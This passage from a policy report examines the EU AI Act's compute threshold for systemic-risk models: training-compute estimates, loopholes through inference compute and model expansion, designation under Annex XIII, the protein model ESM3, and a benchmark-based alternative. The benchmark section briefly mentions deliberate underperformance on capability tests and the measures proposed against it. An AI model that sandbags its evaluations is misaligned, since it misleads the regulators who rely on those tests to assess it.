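| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |
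| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, training time and company statements |

Grok-3's estimated training compute is 46 times the threshold, so no dispute about rollouts or synthetic data could change its classification. Epoch AI warns that the least certain estimates in its wider database may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Even if the Grok-3 estimate were 30 times too high, the true figure would be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the threshold.

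Near the threshold, the effect of the counting rules depends on what an estimate already includes. Estimates based on parameters and training data, like those for Pangu Ultra and GLM-4, generally leave out the compute used to generate private data. Adding it wouldn't change the classification of these two models, which are already above the threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B could cross the threshold if its developer used another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP that the estimate leaves out, an increase of 27%. The estimate for Mistral Large could instead be too high, because a training cost may include failed runs that don't count.

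Errors in the estimates may matter more than any of these choices. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the known figure, wrongly putting the model above the threshold.

The list also covers models worldwide, including those not offered in the EU. For older models, a dispute may have little practical effect before the August 2027 compliance deadline.

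### How many models are above the threshold?

Besides the 33 models, Epoch AI identified 22 that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't rule out being above it. The true number of models above the threshold at the time was therefore probably between 33 and 55, although some of the 33 could be below it. The list stops around mid-2025, so it leaves out the leading models of late 2026. There appears to be no newer full count.

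Around 20 models appeared to exceed the EU threshold at the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which relied on Epoch AI's data. The number has almost certainly grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

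The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, but thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If o1 and o3 share a large pre-training run with another model, they could count as later versions of it under the Commission's broad notion of a model.

### Should the Commission change the threshold?

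Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary, but it sets no review date and doesn't specify how outdated the threshold may become before the Commission must amend it.

The article's two examples of technological change can justify opposite changes to the threshold. Algorithmic improvements let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold with models well behind the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise it. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, because it compares a model with the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of danger.

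Most political pressure has been to raise the threshold. The MLex journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025 and preferred to keep it separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law.

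Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They think tracking a fixed level of capability would become harder as algorithms improve. A rule based on rank alone would be hard to apply, because a developer can't know before training how its model will compare with others. The recommended approach would still give developers a FLOP figure to plan around, and the regulator would update it.

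That figure would need frequent updates. In Epoch AI's middle projection, about 30 notable models would exceed even a 10^26 FLOP threshold by the start of 2027, and over 200 would by 2030. This projection assumes that the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, or roughly tenfold every 18 months.

A higher threshold would also only shift the disputes over counting to larger models. The invented model would no longer be near the threshold, but Claude Opus 4 might be, since Epoch AI estimates its training compute at between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

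The main argument for keeping the threshold unchanged is legal stability. Developers commit chips and money months before training ends, and a lower threshold could give them duties they hadn't planned for. A higher one could free a company from those duties just after it had paid to meet them. Scheduled reviews with enough notice would reduce both problems, so stability is a better argument against sudden changes than against all changes.

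Another argument is that older models remain dangerous. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, question why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They think the compute threshold can miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large models that few people use. A higher threshold would miss more of these small systems but catch fewer of the little-used large models.

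By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, and tens of models were expected to cross it in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Digital Omnibus took effect in July and left Article 51 unchanged. It also didn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

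The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December 2026, but it has started to use its enforcement powers. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Compute spent when a model answers

Under every way of counting, training compute excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, because answering does not change the model's weights. Using more compute at that stage can still make the answers much better. For example, a reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can have a model try a problem many times and select the best attempt.

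Pistillo and Villalobos warn that developers could avoid the threshold by using less compute to train a model and more to generate its answers. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than is optimal for answering usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. A developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by using 10^24 for training, a tenth of the EU threshold. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They caution that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure these reductions.

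For a popular product, using more compute per answer to save training compute can increase total compute. If an ordinary answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which is about 1,000 tokens from a 100-billion-parameter model, a thousandfold increase raises it to 2 × 10^17. After about 500 million answers, the extra compute would equal the training compute saved. A chatbot with many users could reach that number quickly. Someone who needs only a few very good answers, perhaps to find a flaw in critical software, would use far less extra compute than was saved in training.

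Erben and colleagues also say that inference compute has weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their test scores, because the extra compute these models use to answer may change how scores relate to training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the EU take into account the compute a model uses to answer questions, but adding it to the training total would not work well, because the total would grow with every question and so measure how popular a model is. A limit on compute per answer would fit better, but customers often decide how long a model works on a task, and providers have no control over this once the weights are open. Testing a model with ample compute would show more directly what it can do.

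The same paper discusses model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model and then enlarges it instead of training a large one from scratch. It recommends that regulators allow for a compute saving of 20% to 76%. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might then take between 2.9 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24. The EU rule on reused weights would count the small model's training, but the total could still be below the threshold.

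### Designating a model below the threshold

Before designating a model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy use
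- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The annex doesn't give the criteria weights or require a minimum score. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market due to its reach if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

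If the developer in the worked case published its synthetic data and claimed a total of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could still consider the model's size, test results and users when deciding whether to designate it. If 12,000 EU businesses were registered users, that would trigger the presumption about reach, but the Commission would still have to make an overall assessment. Training compute is one of the criteria, so the Commission could also consider how close the model was to the threshold. The power to designate models therefore makes the way compute is counted less decisive, though each model requires a separate decision.

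Hacker and colleagues object that Annex XIII remains tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They argue that a weaker model could cause widespread harm because many institutions depend on it, yet still be hard to fit into the Act's notion of systemic risk.

### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3's providers should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, but conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 now.

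Their case for regulation starts from a chain of seven steps between intending a biological attack and carrying it out. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier. This is their own qualitative assessment, based on the model's documentation rather than experiments. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. Obtaining materials and working in a laboratory remain serious obstacles.

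The legal argument relies on the Commission designating ESM3, because the model is well below 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that the legislators had biological models in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and the 10^23 FLOP criterion in its Guidelines covers only models that generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and the Guidelines give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose.

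Qureshi and colleagues reply that the Act never defines "significant generality". ESM3 performs several distinct tasks within biology, and recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision at scale. The Guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could adopt this broader reading. But the reference to biological sequences is only limited support for this reading, because it could also cover a language model that reads and writes such sequences.

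The paper gives a compute figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. The usual shortcut gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through that data, so the developer would have needed about 165 passes to reach the stated figure. The figure probably belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters. If so, the small version that anyone can download may also fall below the 10^23 mark, contrary to the paper's claim.

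Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which could be combined:

- The Commission could interpret the Act broadly and designate ESM3 now.
- It could change the language criterion in the Guidelines, for example by adding a test for generality within one field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls on goods with civilian and military uses.

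They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy but also want the Commission to revise the Guidelines. Amending the Act would be more robust but slower. Export controls would not address misuse by people already in the EU.

### Classifying models by benchmark

A capability test would avoid most disputes about counting. The invented model would get the same score whether its developer published the synthetic data or kept it private. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, describes how a regulator could combine existing benchmarks into one score.

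The researchers' possible set of benchmarks includes MMLU-Pro for broad knowledge, GPQA-diamond for advanced science, MATH-level-5 for difficult mathematics and HumanEval for programming. It could also include parts of two benchmarks for longer software and machine-learning tasks. The researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. They cite earlier work in which three such combinations explained 97% of the variation.

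The regulator would then choose a reference model and compare other models' weighted scores with its score. With invented weights of 30% for knowledge, 30% for science, 20% for mathematics and 20% for programming, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Knowledge | Science | Mathematics | Programming | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 72 | 54 | 70 | 90 | 69.8 |
| New model | 70 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 69.0 |

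The new model is better at mathematics but falls below the reference overall, so it would not have high-impact capabilities under this test. To reduce testing, the proposal exempts a model that does poorly on individual benchmarks from the remaining ones.

Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as their example of a reference model but leave the choice to the regulator. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so using it in late 2026 would capture many models well behind the most capable ones. They recommend updating the benchmarks, reference model and procedures every six months. This would keep the test closer to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but providers could face two changes to the standard in a year.

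The study argues that benchmarks can be more robust than FLOP because they reflect the quality of the training data. But providers would have a reason to make their models underperform on them, and models may have seen the questions in training. The study proposes measures against deliberate underperformance and suggests that keeping benchmarks private could reduce leaks. It also acknowledges that the results depend on which models and benchmarks the regulator includes, and leaves open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under the Act.

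A set of general benchmarks would probably miss ESM3, which can't answer questions in human language. The researchers note that programming tests would not help assess biological capabilities. Before training, a developer could only forecast a model's scores from those of smaller models, and the regulator would have to decide whether to trust the forecast.
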